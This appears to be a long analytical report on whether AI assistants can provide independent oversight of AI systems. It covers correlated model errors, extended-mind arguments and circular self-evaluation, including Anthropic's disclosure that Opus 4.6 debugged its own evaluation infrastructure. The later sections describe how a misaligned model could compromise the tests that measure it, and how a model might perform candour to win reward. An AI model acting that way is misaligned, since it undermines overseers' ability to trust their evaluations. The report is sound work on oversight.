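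Ghanem points out that switching vendors changes a model's tuning and perhaps its ancestry, but the training data typically still overlap. He cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same coding errors.

Buyers can't always tell which models are related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

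### How often two models give the same wrong answer

That pair was extreme. To find out what is typical, Kim and colleagues took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models) and one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models). They counted how often the wrong answers matched, out of the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. This excludes the agreement that accurate models reach by being right.

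On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choice. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice.

An overseer who compares the system's answer with the assistant's can still notice a problem when the two are wrong in different ways, but when both give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation.

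Kim and colleagues also estimated that two models from the same company agree on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on wrong answers rose by about 13 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face, whether or not they came from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Their measure, CAPA, is

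(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means the pair agrees no more than independent models would. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Mistakes were more alike in the groups with more accurate models. This complicates oversight because people find a stronger model's mistakes harder to spot, and so have more reason to rely on AI to find them. But the models in both studies are now far behind the best ones, and neither study can show whether the trend has continued.

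Both studies also assume that independent models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Exam writers often include one especially tempting wrong answer, so part of the measured similarity may come from the questions.

### How shared weak spots let errors through

The covariance formula from the earlier section on independence gives the rate at which errors get past a checker.

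Suppose that in a given case the system produces a flaw with probability b, and the checker would miss that flaw with probability t. If nothing else connects the two in that case, an undetected flaw has probability b × t. The overall rate of undetected flaws is the average of b × t across all cases. By definition, the covariance of b and t is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Therefore

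undetected flaws = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The next table applies this to a workload in which half the cases are easy and half are hard.

| Cases | Flaw rate | Miss rate | Undetected flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy half | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Hard half | 18% | 50% | 9% |
| All cases | 10% | 30% | 4.6% |

Independence predicts that 10% × 30% = 3% of cases will contain an undetected flaw. The true figure is 4.6%, and the covariance is the remaining 1.6%. In 1,000 cases, 46 flaws get through instead of 30. The checker misses 46% of the system's flaws despite an average miss rate of 30%, because nine in ten of those flaws are in the hard half. (Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio divides the first percentage by the second, which gives about 1.5 here.)

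Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the original form of this result for N-version programming, a safety technique in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. They treated the teams as random draws from one population of programmers, so b and t are the same function and the covariance becomes a variance. A variance can't be negative, so even teams that never communicate will fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. This turns the variance back into a covariance, which can be negative if one team's hard cases are easy for the other.

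*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Individually the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent.

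Knight and Leveson first checked whether each university had its own typical mistakes, but the shared faults they analysed all involved programs from both universities. One shared fault was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy.

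### Whether changing vendors helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied the same reasoning to AI models that check claims. They tested 15 models from five families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, on five sets of true and false claims. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, false agreement is

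p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term depends only on the models' accuracy, while the second also depends on whether they make mistakes on the same claims. Gorbett and colleagues could therefore tell whether a pair did better because its models were more accurate or because their mistakes were more independent.

The comparison between families used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activity, instead of the models' written answers. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rise was partly an artefact, because two families each had only one model, which was relatively inaccurate and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without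 those two families, false agreement with the second type of probe was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs.

The small benefit follows from the formula. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving one model's error rate reduces it to 6.3%. An agency could easily lose more by choosing a less accurate assistant from another vendor than it gains from the lower correlation.

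False agreement varied far more between individual pairs than between families, ranging from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that buyers should test the particular pair on realistic cases instead of relying on the vendor's name. This seems right, especially since other studies disagree about how much family matters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a clear family effect on one of its datasets, but shared errors remained substantial there too.

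Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI judges label about 1,000 items and calculated that their verdicts carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimates that, on similar language tasks, a panel of 32 is worth about two independent votes. An agency that gives its overseers three different assistants should therefore expect a smaller improvement than the jury calculation suggested, because that calculation assumed the assistants were independent.

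### Exam questions and real reviews

Several experiments with more open tasks suggest that the similarity between models' mistakes isn't just a product of multiple-choice tests. These experiments matter because an official who reads a safety report isn't choosing between four options, and models that fail the same exam questions might still notice different problems in a document.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents built on 23 models. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Twenty-seven programs never failed. The other 21 formed 158 pairs from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly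 the same inputs. Many of the failing programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for a single program to 131 per million for a majority of three. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so changing vendors could have removed the errors here by bringing in a more accurate system.

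Different models also tend to make similar errors when they estimate quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between models' average errors, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme values.

In a test closer to oversight, Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. This is a correlation, and the researchers say proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

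None of these experiments tests whether an assistant notices what a report leaves out, which was the failure in the hospital example. Gorbett and colleagues also used fixed claims, and they suspect errors may correlate more when one model checks another's output.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

Models might err on the same questions because they share a gap in their training data or because those questions are hard. The number of undetected flaws is the same either way, since the covariance of the models' errors is the same, but the cause affects the remedy. A person working unaided may notice what models miss because of a shared training gap, but removing the assistant won't help if the question is hard for people too.

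The evidence is mixed on whether question difficulty explains why models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend they observed. But Gorbett and colleagues think shared difficulty is a likely reason why changing model families helps so little. Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models appear to make the same mistakes, but in the estimation study, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

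The two programming experiments show that people and models can share a weakness. Four of Knight and Leveson's students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results at the program's limited precision. Forty years later, programs written by one of Google's Gemini models failed for almost the same reason, after replacing an angle with its complement. The studies of language models described here did not give unaided people and models the same cases, so they do not measure how much of the models' shared error also affects people.

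### Checks that work differently

A checker that uses a different method may do better than one from a different vendor. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analyses an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway-signalling programs. Some read the code and others ran tests. In one program, the average reader missed 44% of the faults and the average tester 49%, so a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7% if their misses were independent. The figure calculated fault by fault was 17.9%, because testers tended to find the faults that readers overlooked. In the other program it was 19.9%, slightly worse than the 19.4% expected under independence.

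Some software tools differ from language models even more than testing differs from reading. For instance, a formal proof checker applies fixed logical rules to verify a proof that a program meets its specification. It isn't trained on internet text, so it can't pick up misconceptions from it. But Ghanem limits the benefit to the kinds of flaws that such tools cover, and a program can meet its specification even if the specification fails to account for children.

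In the hospital example, a ten-line script that tallied the patients' ages in the test questions would have shown that no patient was a child. But someone would first have to think of tallying ages, and an official who asked the assistant what to tally might never get that suggestion.

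## The argument that an AI-assisted overseer becomes part of the system overseen

So far, this report has treated the overseer and the AI assistant as two sources that may or may not make the same mistakes. According to the extended mind thesis, tools outside the body can literally be parts of a person's mind, so the two could be a single source. If the assistant is such a tool, an official who uses it to check a related AI system may be checking that system with part of the system itself. We could then conclude that the check is compromised without measuring their shared errors.

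### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere to record what he needs to remember. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. Their general principle is that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens elsewhere.

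Clark and Chalmers don't count every reference book as part of its user's mind. They consider three features of Otto's use of his notebook crucial: he rarely acts without it when it would be relevant, he can consult it easily, and he automatically accepts what it says. They are unsure whether it is also crucial that each entry is there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time.

With an AI assistant in place of the notebook, the argument runs as follows:

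1. A tool that is constantly available, and that a person trusts and uses as they would their own reasoning, is part of that person's mind.
2. Some overseers use their assistants in this way.
3. The assistant is the overseen system.
4. So part of such an overseer's mind is the system that they oversee.
5. A check that shares a part with what it checks is not independent.

If all this is right, such an overseer's check is not independent. But that wouldn't mean the overseer has become part of the system, just as a person with a pacemaker isn't part of the pacemaker.

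### Part of the mind or a support for it

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, objects to premise 1 on the grounds that a process can depend on something that isn't part of it. Historians can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Likewise, a psychologist may need to study Otto's notebook to explain how he finds his way around, even if his mind ends at his skin. Rupert's more modest view, which he calls embedded cognition, is that thinking relies heavily, and often in unexpected ways, on things outside the body that are not part of it. He argues that if this view explains people's behaviour as well as extended cognition does, we should prefer it because it departs less from what we already accept.

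Clark and Chalmers anticipate the suggestion that Otto only has a belief about what is written in his notebook. They answer that this explanation takes "one step too many", since nobody explains Inga's walk to 53rd Street by her beliefs about her memory.

A third view treats the difference as one of degree. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who places cases like Otto's at the far end of a range of outside supports for thinking. A tool's place in that range depends partly on how much the person trusts it, how long they have used it and how much it has adapted to them. Otto's notebook scores much higher on these factors than a metro map used on a weekend trip.

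The choice between these views matters less for oversight than for the philosophy of mind. If Rupert is right, premise 1 is false and the argument fails. But even if an AI only supports an official's thinking, the official can rely on it so heavily that every one of its mistakes ends up in the file. If parthood comes in degrees, the argument can show at most that independence is reduced by some unknown amount, and someone would have to measure the errors to find out how much.

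### Which overseers meet the conditions

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That description could now fit an official who opens an AI assistant for every file. The official may still not meet the condition of prior acceptance, because Otto accepted each address before he wrote it down, while the official has never seen the assistant's summary of a new safety report before. An assistant that searches the official's own notes comes closer to meeting this condition. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) see a convergence between the extended mind thesis and language models that look up stored documents before answering.

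Automatic acceptance is a bigger problem for premise 2. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that it is both a classic condition of extension and the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. They conclude that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended", because a person using it well doesn't accept its answers automatically.

Of the three officials, only the one who pastes the assistant's verdict into the file accepts it the way Otto accepts his notebook entries. But by Goldman's formula, a pasted verdict adds no evidence, whether or not the assistant is part of anyone's mind. So in the clearest case for premise 2, we could already fault the check on simpler grounds.

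The argument applies better to smaller acts of trust. An official who checks every step of the assistant's reasoning may still unthinkingly accept its choice of which pages to summarise.

Premise 2 also fails when an overseer delegates too much. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines a cognitive extender as something outside a person that is coupled to them and improves their thinking. Without it, they lose all of the benefit, or end up worse off than before if they have lost a skill they once had. An AI extender is one that uses AI. The paper distinguishes a person extended by a tool from two parties working together, and calls the tool's lack of autonomy "crucial" to the difference. A translator who works through a novel with a translation program, correcting it where it tends to fail, is extended by the program, while someone who sends it the whole novel has outsourced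 the job. By this standard, an official who has an AI agent read all 400 pages of a safety report and return a finished review has outsourced the review, and the agent isn't part of the official's mind.

### Which system is the assistant identical to?

Premise 3 depends on what "the system" refers to.

| Meaning of "the system" | When the assistant is the overseen system | What the two have in common |
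| --- | --- | --- |
| One running copy | Someone asks a chatbot to check an answer it has just given in the same conversation | Everything, including mistakes already made in the conversation |
| The trained model | An agency uses the same release that it is evaluating | All learned misconceptions and gaps, but not every chance slip |
| The model family | The assistant is another version from the same developer | Probably much of the training data and tuning |
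| The company | One company supplies both | An owner with an interest in the verdict, and possibly some technology |

The argument applies most literally to a single running copy of an AI, which could be both part of an official's thinking and the system under review. But an official who evaluates a hospital's AI system rarely uses the copy the hospital is running.

The wording of premise 3 becomes misleading when applied to the trained model. A trained model is a large set of numbers that a company can copy onto any number of machines. If a stranger carried a photocopy of Otto's notebook, both men would have any wrong address Otto had written down, but they wouldn't share a part of their minds. Similarly, an official and a hospital that use separate copies of one model share its content, which causes their shared errors.

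In the earlier hospital example, the official's assistant ran on the company's previous model. Premise 3 is false there if "the system" means a running copy or a trained model, and true only if it means the model family or the company. The official still missed the appendix. Using a different model family would not have reliably prevented this, since models from different companies also share many errors.

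Even supporters of the extended mind thesis may not accept step 4. *Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI can become part of a person's mind, but includes only the information that the person can interact with. When someone searches Google, the search engine's hidden calculations don't become part of the searcher's mind. On this account, the official's mind might extend to the two-page summary, but not to the model that wrote it.

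### Shared parts and shared errors

Suppose an author's draft chapter contains 100 errors. Eighty are slips of the pen, and 20 are mistakes she learned from a bad textbook and believes to be correct. When she rereads the chapter, she catches nine in ten of the slips and none of the textbook mistakes, 72 in all. Her twin sister, who is equally careful and learned from the same textbook, also catches 72. An equally careful colleague who learned from a better book catches 90.

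The author used the same brain to write and to check, and she still caught most of her errors. Sharing a part with the source of an error is therefore not sufficient to make a check worthless. It isn't necessary for shared error either, because the twin has a brain of her own and misses exactly the same 20 mistakes. (Real authors often see what they meant to write, so the twin might do slightly better on the slips. That is again a fact about who misses which errors.)

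Ganapini and colleagues give a similar example from psychology. People can notice and correct some of their own unconscious biases by thinking carefully. One part of a mind can check another if the two make different mistakes.

Premise 5 becomes true if we rewrite it to say that a check loses independence when it takes on the errors of what it checks. The argument then needs only the two earlier claims, that overseers absorb the assistant's errors and that the overseen system makes the same ones, so we don't have to settle where the overseer's mind ends. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a parallel conclusion about moral responsibility, that a person's ability to act depends on their tools whether the tools are part of their thinking or only influence it.

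### Influence the overseer does not notice

The idea that an assistant can become part of a mind might still help explain why overseers miss the assistant's influence. An official who reads "recommend approval" knows the opinion came from the assistant and can reject it. If the assistant has already selected which documents the official sees, the official may not notice anything that looks like an opinion to reject.

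Several researchers call this influence "System 0". The name builds on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (2024), Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues proposed adding System 0, a layer of AI that processes information before either kind of thinking begins. Ganapini and colleagues give the example of the AI-written overview at the top of a Google search, which chooses and compares websites for the reader while shaping what the reader knows.

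Ganapini and colleagues contrast System 0 with a rival proposal by Shaw and Nave, who describe AI as a "System 3" that people consult and to which they sometimes surrender their judgment. Ganapini and colleagues object that people can only surrender to something outside themselves, and that accepting a confident answer from a machine resembles accepting one from a doctor. They think the newer danger is influence that people experience as their own thinking. If so, advising people to be more critical of AI recommendations won't be enough, because people can only be critical of influence they recognise.

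The evidence for this is suggestive but mixed. In a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who made simulated medical diagnoses with help from a biased AI system kept making the same kind of mistake after the help stopped. Ganapini and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI had become part of how the participants thought. But by Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition, an extender's effect ends when the extender is gone, so the lasting bias looks more like something the participants had learned from the AI.

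Another of their examples is the "AI Ghostwriter Effect", in which people claim authorship of text that AI wrote for them. But the same people said the text did not feel like theirs, which suggests they could tell where it came from. A study of AI-suggested email replies fits the theory better, because users reported difficulty separating the suggested wording from what they had meant to say. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for work of this kind, which falls between what a person directs from within and what an outside process adds. An official who accepts half of a suggested sentence and rewrites the rest may not know afterwards whose assessment the sentence expresses.

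Rupert's embedded view is consistent with all of these findings, so none of them requires the assistant to be literally part of the mind. But they still matter for oversight. If a bias can persist after someone stops using the tool, an official who works without the assistant for an afternoon may reproduce its mistakes.

### A company that can change how its overseer thinks

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a false address that someone else had written in his notebook, but they leave the question open. They suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

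An overseer's assistant is easier to tamper with than a notebook, because the company that supplies it can usually change it remotely. Suppose a company updates its model to write shorter summaries, and the model begins to leave out appendices. An official who uses the model at the agency that regulates the company would then read less of each safety report, though no one at the agency had decided this. This could happen even if the agency met every test of organisational independence and the company did not intend to influence its regulator.

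*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that constraining an AI system people have come to reason with intervenes in their thinking. A company that does this on a large scale, it argues, owes users an account of what it is doing and why, and of how they can consent or object. The argument is meant to hold even if the AI only supports the user's mind. Ganapini and colleagues go further and describe "cognitive colonization", in which a tool brings someone else's goals into a person's thinking. The person cannot see these goals and would reject the results on reflection. Their main example is the commercial goal of keeping users engaged, which favours comfort over friction. An assistant built on that principle might describe a worrying test result in reassuring terms. Ganapini and colleagues present colonization as a theoretical idea that researchers have not yet cleanly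 isolated in experiments.

Here the extended mind thesis changes the moral description more than the risk. If a manufacturer could secretly adjust the scales that a trading inspector uses, the inspections would be unreliable even if the scales were not part of the inspector's mind. The thesis adds a reason to think that the company has wronged the official personally, as well as misleading the agency. Whether or not the thesis is right, the agency needs to know when its AI assistant has changed.

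Individual users can take some precautions. Clark's 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, argues that AI systems can in principle become parts of our minds. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises the article as recommending "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that help people judge which mental tasks to hand over and whether the result improves their thinking. These habits should help an official spot a bad recommendation or a doubtful citation. They help less when the assistant's summary leaves out an appendix, unless the official sometimes opens the full report. An official who asks the assistant whether its summary is complete is still relying on the assistant.

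### Who is extending whom

The thesis also supports a more hopeful conclusion. If the assistant becomes part of the official, the official can read faster and remember more, and is still the one overseeing. In a passage that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes, Clark wrote that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound", with the brain as its core and, at present, its most active part.

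Hernández-Orallo and Vold's example of a translator shows how this could work. A person who knows something of both languages, and knows where the program tends to fail, can produce a better translation than either could alone. Similarly, an official who knows that the assistant neglects appendices could read those personally and let the assistant summarise the main text. The official would then catch more errors than before, including some that the assistant shares with the overseen system. Giuseppe Riva, one of the psychologists behind System 0, has a similar hope. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, he told Communications of the ACM that his proposal differs from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's earlier "System Zero", which works beneath people's awareness and can limit their choices. According to the article, Riva's version could have many of the same effects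 without careful design.

If the assistant is part of the official, its mistakes are plausibly the official's too, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that this could dilute the developer's responsibility. They also expect companies to favour people extended by AI wherever the law forbids a machine to work alone or requires a person to supervise it. The person would satisfy the law while the machine made the decisions. They call people used in this way extended "zombies".

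In such a case, the human may extend the AI system instead of the reverse, which their definition of an extender allows. A clerk who approves every case without thinking supplies a click that the software needs to finish its work, and so comes closest to literally becoming part of the system overseen. Baum and Laux reached the same conclusion from the clerk's role in the process, without relying on a theory of the mind.

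In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that supervision from outside breaks down once a tool has reshaped the thinking its supervisor would use to supervise it. They conclude that researchers should study the person and the AI as one unit, in which each constrains the other, instead of treating AI as a separate thing to control. They call this arrangement symbiotic cognition. People would keep responsibility for goals and value judgments, while AI would contribute pattern recognition and rapid searches through information. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework or the System 0 theory it draws on.

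It makes sense to study the overseer and the AI assistant as a pair, because an agency acts on the verdict they produce together. But that verdict can be wrong, and someone outside the pair still has to find out when it is. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest, among other measures, how far a person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. Barnett's student with the die would score well on that measure by disagreeing at random. A better test would include cases with known answers that the assistant gets wrong, and count how often the person corrects them.

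Such a test may require taking the assistant away for some cases to see what the person can contribute alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold think that this could become hard to justify in education as AI extenders grow more integrated, and perhaps even unethical, since it would mean examining someone without part of their mind. An overseer's position is different from a student's because the agency has to know whether the official errs on the same cases as the machine, and it can't learn that if it only observes the two together.

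## Checking an AI system with its own help

An agency could use its AI assistant to help check whether the assistant is reliable. AI companies already do something similar when they use a model, or a closely related one, to repair the software that tests the model, analyse the results and grade the answers. Relying on a source to establish its own reliability is called epistemic circularity. Philosophers disagree about whether it is always a mistake, and their reasons help to show when a model can safely take part in its own evaluation.

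### A gauge that certifies itself

In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston examined the argument that our senses are reliable because they have a good track record. Someone lists many true beliefs they formed by looking or listening, and concludes that the senses are usually right. The conclusion isn't one of the premises, so the argument isn't circular in the ordinary way. But the person relied on their senses throughout, because they could only find out that the beliefs were true by looking and listening.

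Jonathan Vogel gave a starker example in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). Roxanne trusts her car's petrol gauge, though she has never learned whether it works. Whenever she looks at it, she notes the reading and also comes to believe that the tank is that full. From this she concludes that the gauge was right this time. After a few months of this reasoning, which Vogel calls bootstrapping, the gauge has a perfect record and she decides that it is reliable, without ever having checked the tank.

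A gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record. The record is equally probable whether or not the gauge works, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is no evidence that the gauge works. The same is true of the followers' agreement with their guru in Goldman's example.

Reliabilism holds, roughly, that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know the process is reliable. If Roxanne's gauge works, each step of her reasoning is reliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that she knows the gauge is reliable. Vogel took this as a reason to reject reliabilism.

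Stewart Cohen's *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) extends the problem to other theories. Cohen imagines shopping for a red table with his son, who worries that the table might be white with a red light shining on it. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't white under a red light. The logic is valid, but the boy has learned nothing about the lighting. Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it would block such answers. But they would need another source to establish that reliability, and would have to know that it was reliable too, so it is hard to see how anyone could start.

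### What circular support can do for someone in doubt

Some philosophers accept easy knowledge because they think we could have no knowledge without it. James Van Cleve defends this position in *Is Knowledge Easy—or Impossible?* (2003). In 1986, Alston also concluded that a circular argument can justify its conclusion if the source really is reliable. He was less satisfied with such arguments by 1993, when he wrote in *The Reliability of Sense Perception* that a fortune-teller could use a crystal ball to certify the same crystal ball.

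In *Epistemic Circularity: Malignant and Benign* (2004), Michael Bergmann argues that whether people can use a source to judge its own reliability depends on whether they already doubt it. People who have no doubts about their eyesight can harmlessly rely on it when they conclude that it is good, but people who seriously doubt a source, or aren't sure whether to trust it, can't settle the matter by consulting it.

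An overseer's job puts them in the doubter's position. An engineer who has worked with a model for months may know, by the reliabilist's standard, that its test results are sound. But a regulator can't tell this engineer from an equally confident one at another company whose model has made its own tests unreliable. The regulator therefore needs evidence that would look different if the engineer were wrong.

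### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's remedy

Computer science has a concrete version of this problem in compilers, the programs that translate the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so an existing compiler has to translate each new version.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how checking a system with its own help can go wrong in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A programmer alters a compiler so that it adds a secret entrance whenever it translates the program that checks users' passwords. It also adds both changes whenever it translates a compiler. The programmer then restores the compiler's original source code. Anyone who reads that code finds nothing wrong, and rebuilding the compiler from it requires the altered compiler, which adds both changes again.

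David A. Wheeler developed a remedy in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). It requires a second compiler that doesn't contain the same flaw:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from step 1 won't match the suspect compiler, because two compilers rarely generate the same machine instructions. But it should behave as the source code specifies, so in step 2 it should produce exactly what an uncorrupted version of the suspect compiler would produce from its own source. If the results differ, something is wrong. Wheeler's later dissertation applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted.

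In Wheeler's method, the second compiler can have faults of its own, as long as they don't affect this translation in the same way. But a match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the code.

The remedy works less well for AI evaluation. Wheeler's comparison has exactly one right result, so any difference is a warning. Two AI graders can reasonably give the same answer different marks, and they can agree because they share a mistake, which often happens even with models from different companies. A trained model also has no source code that a person could read to learn what it will do. A second grader can reveal errors, but its agreement is much weaker evidence than a match between compilers.

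### Help that an overseer can use safely

Using a model's help to check that same model does no harm when the overseer can verify the model's work without trusting it. If a model writes a mathematical proof and a proof checker confirms every step, it doesn't matter whether the model is honest or even competent. The same is true of an argument that a person can follow unaided.

Zvi Mowshowitz gives an example in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had read that an outside tester found new weaknesses in one of Anthropic's safeguards, but none as severe as those the company already knew about. He took this as good news until Claude Opus, which he was using to edit the review, pointed out that it wasn't. Once he had seen the objection, Mowshowitz could judge for himself that the known weaknesses were worse than the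 new ones.

A report from someone under suspicion can also be informative if it goes against their own interest. Honest and dishonest people both claim to be honest, so the claim doesn't help tell them apart, but neither has much reason to invent a fault. With AI models, though, we have to guess what their interest is. A model rewarded in training for sounding candid may add a few mild criticisms to any review it writes, whatever the quality of the work.

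The most harmful kind of circular check is one that could not have failed. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Michael Titelbaum (2010) calls this a no-lose investigation because it can support a hypothesis but never count against it. Roxanne's test of her gauge is an example.

People can come close to the same fault without any AI. In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace an entry-level researcher. Its automated tests no longer gave a clear answer, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of the results in his other review, *Claude Opus 4.6*. Eleven employees thought the model was unlikely to replace such a researcher even with three months of improvements to the surrounding tools, three thought it likely with those improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the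 five who thought it likely or already possible, partly because some of their other answers didn't fit, and all five changed or clarified their views, bringing the final count to 0 of 16.

*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raises the possibility that the follow-up pressured the five. Even without pressure, contacting only those who had said yes could lower the count but not raise it. Asking a few of the eleven to explain their answers would have made the survey a fairer test.

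### The model that debugged its own evaluation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which describes how the company tested the model, contains a more direct case of circularity. Anthropic disclosed that staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company saw a risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the infrastructure used to measure its capabilities.

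Anthropic thought the risk was not significant in this case because it considered models trained under its current practices unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It added that the practice could become more dangerous as models improve, because hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

One critic, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, objected that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation, as Mowshowitz reports in the first part of his review. Mowshowitz shared the concern and noted that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.3-Codex.

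Their objection applies most strongly to Anthropic's claim that it found no evidence of dangerous goals. That claim depends on an evaluation, and the question is whether the model could have compromised it. If Opus 4.6 had done so, we would expect a clean result.

But this case is less circular than Roxanne's. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't specify which tests the model worked on, and the company also had reports from staff who used the model, examinations of its internal activity and results from outside testers. The circularity matters to the extent that it lowered the chance of finding a problem.

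Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a new model has dangerous goals, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. The table gives the probability of dangerous goals after the assessment finds nothing.

| Chance that the assessment would reveal dangerous goals | Probability of dangerous goals after an all-clear |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
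| 0% | 5.0% |

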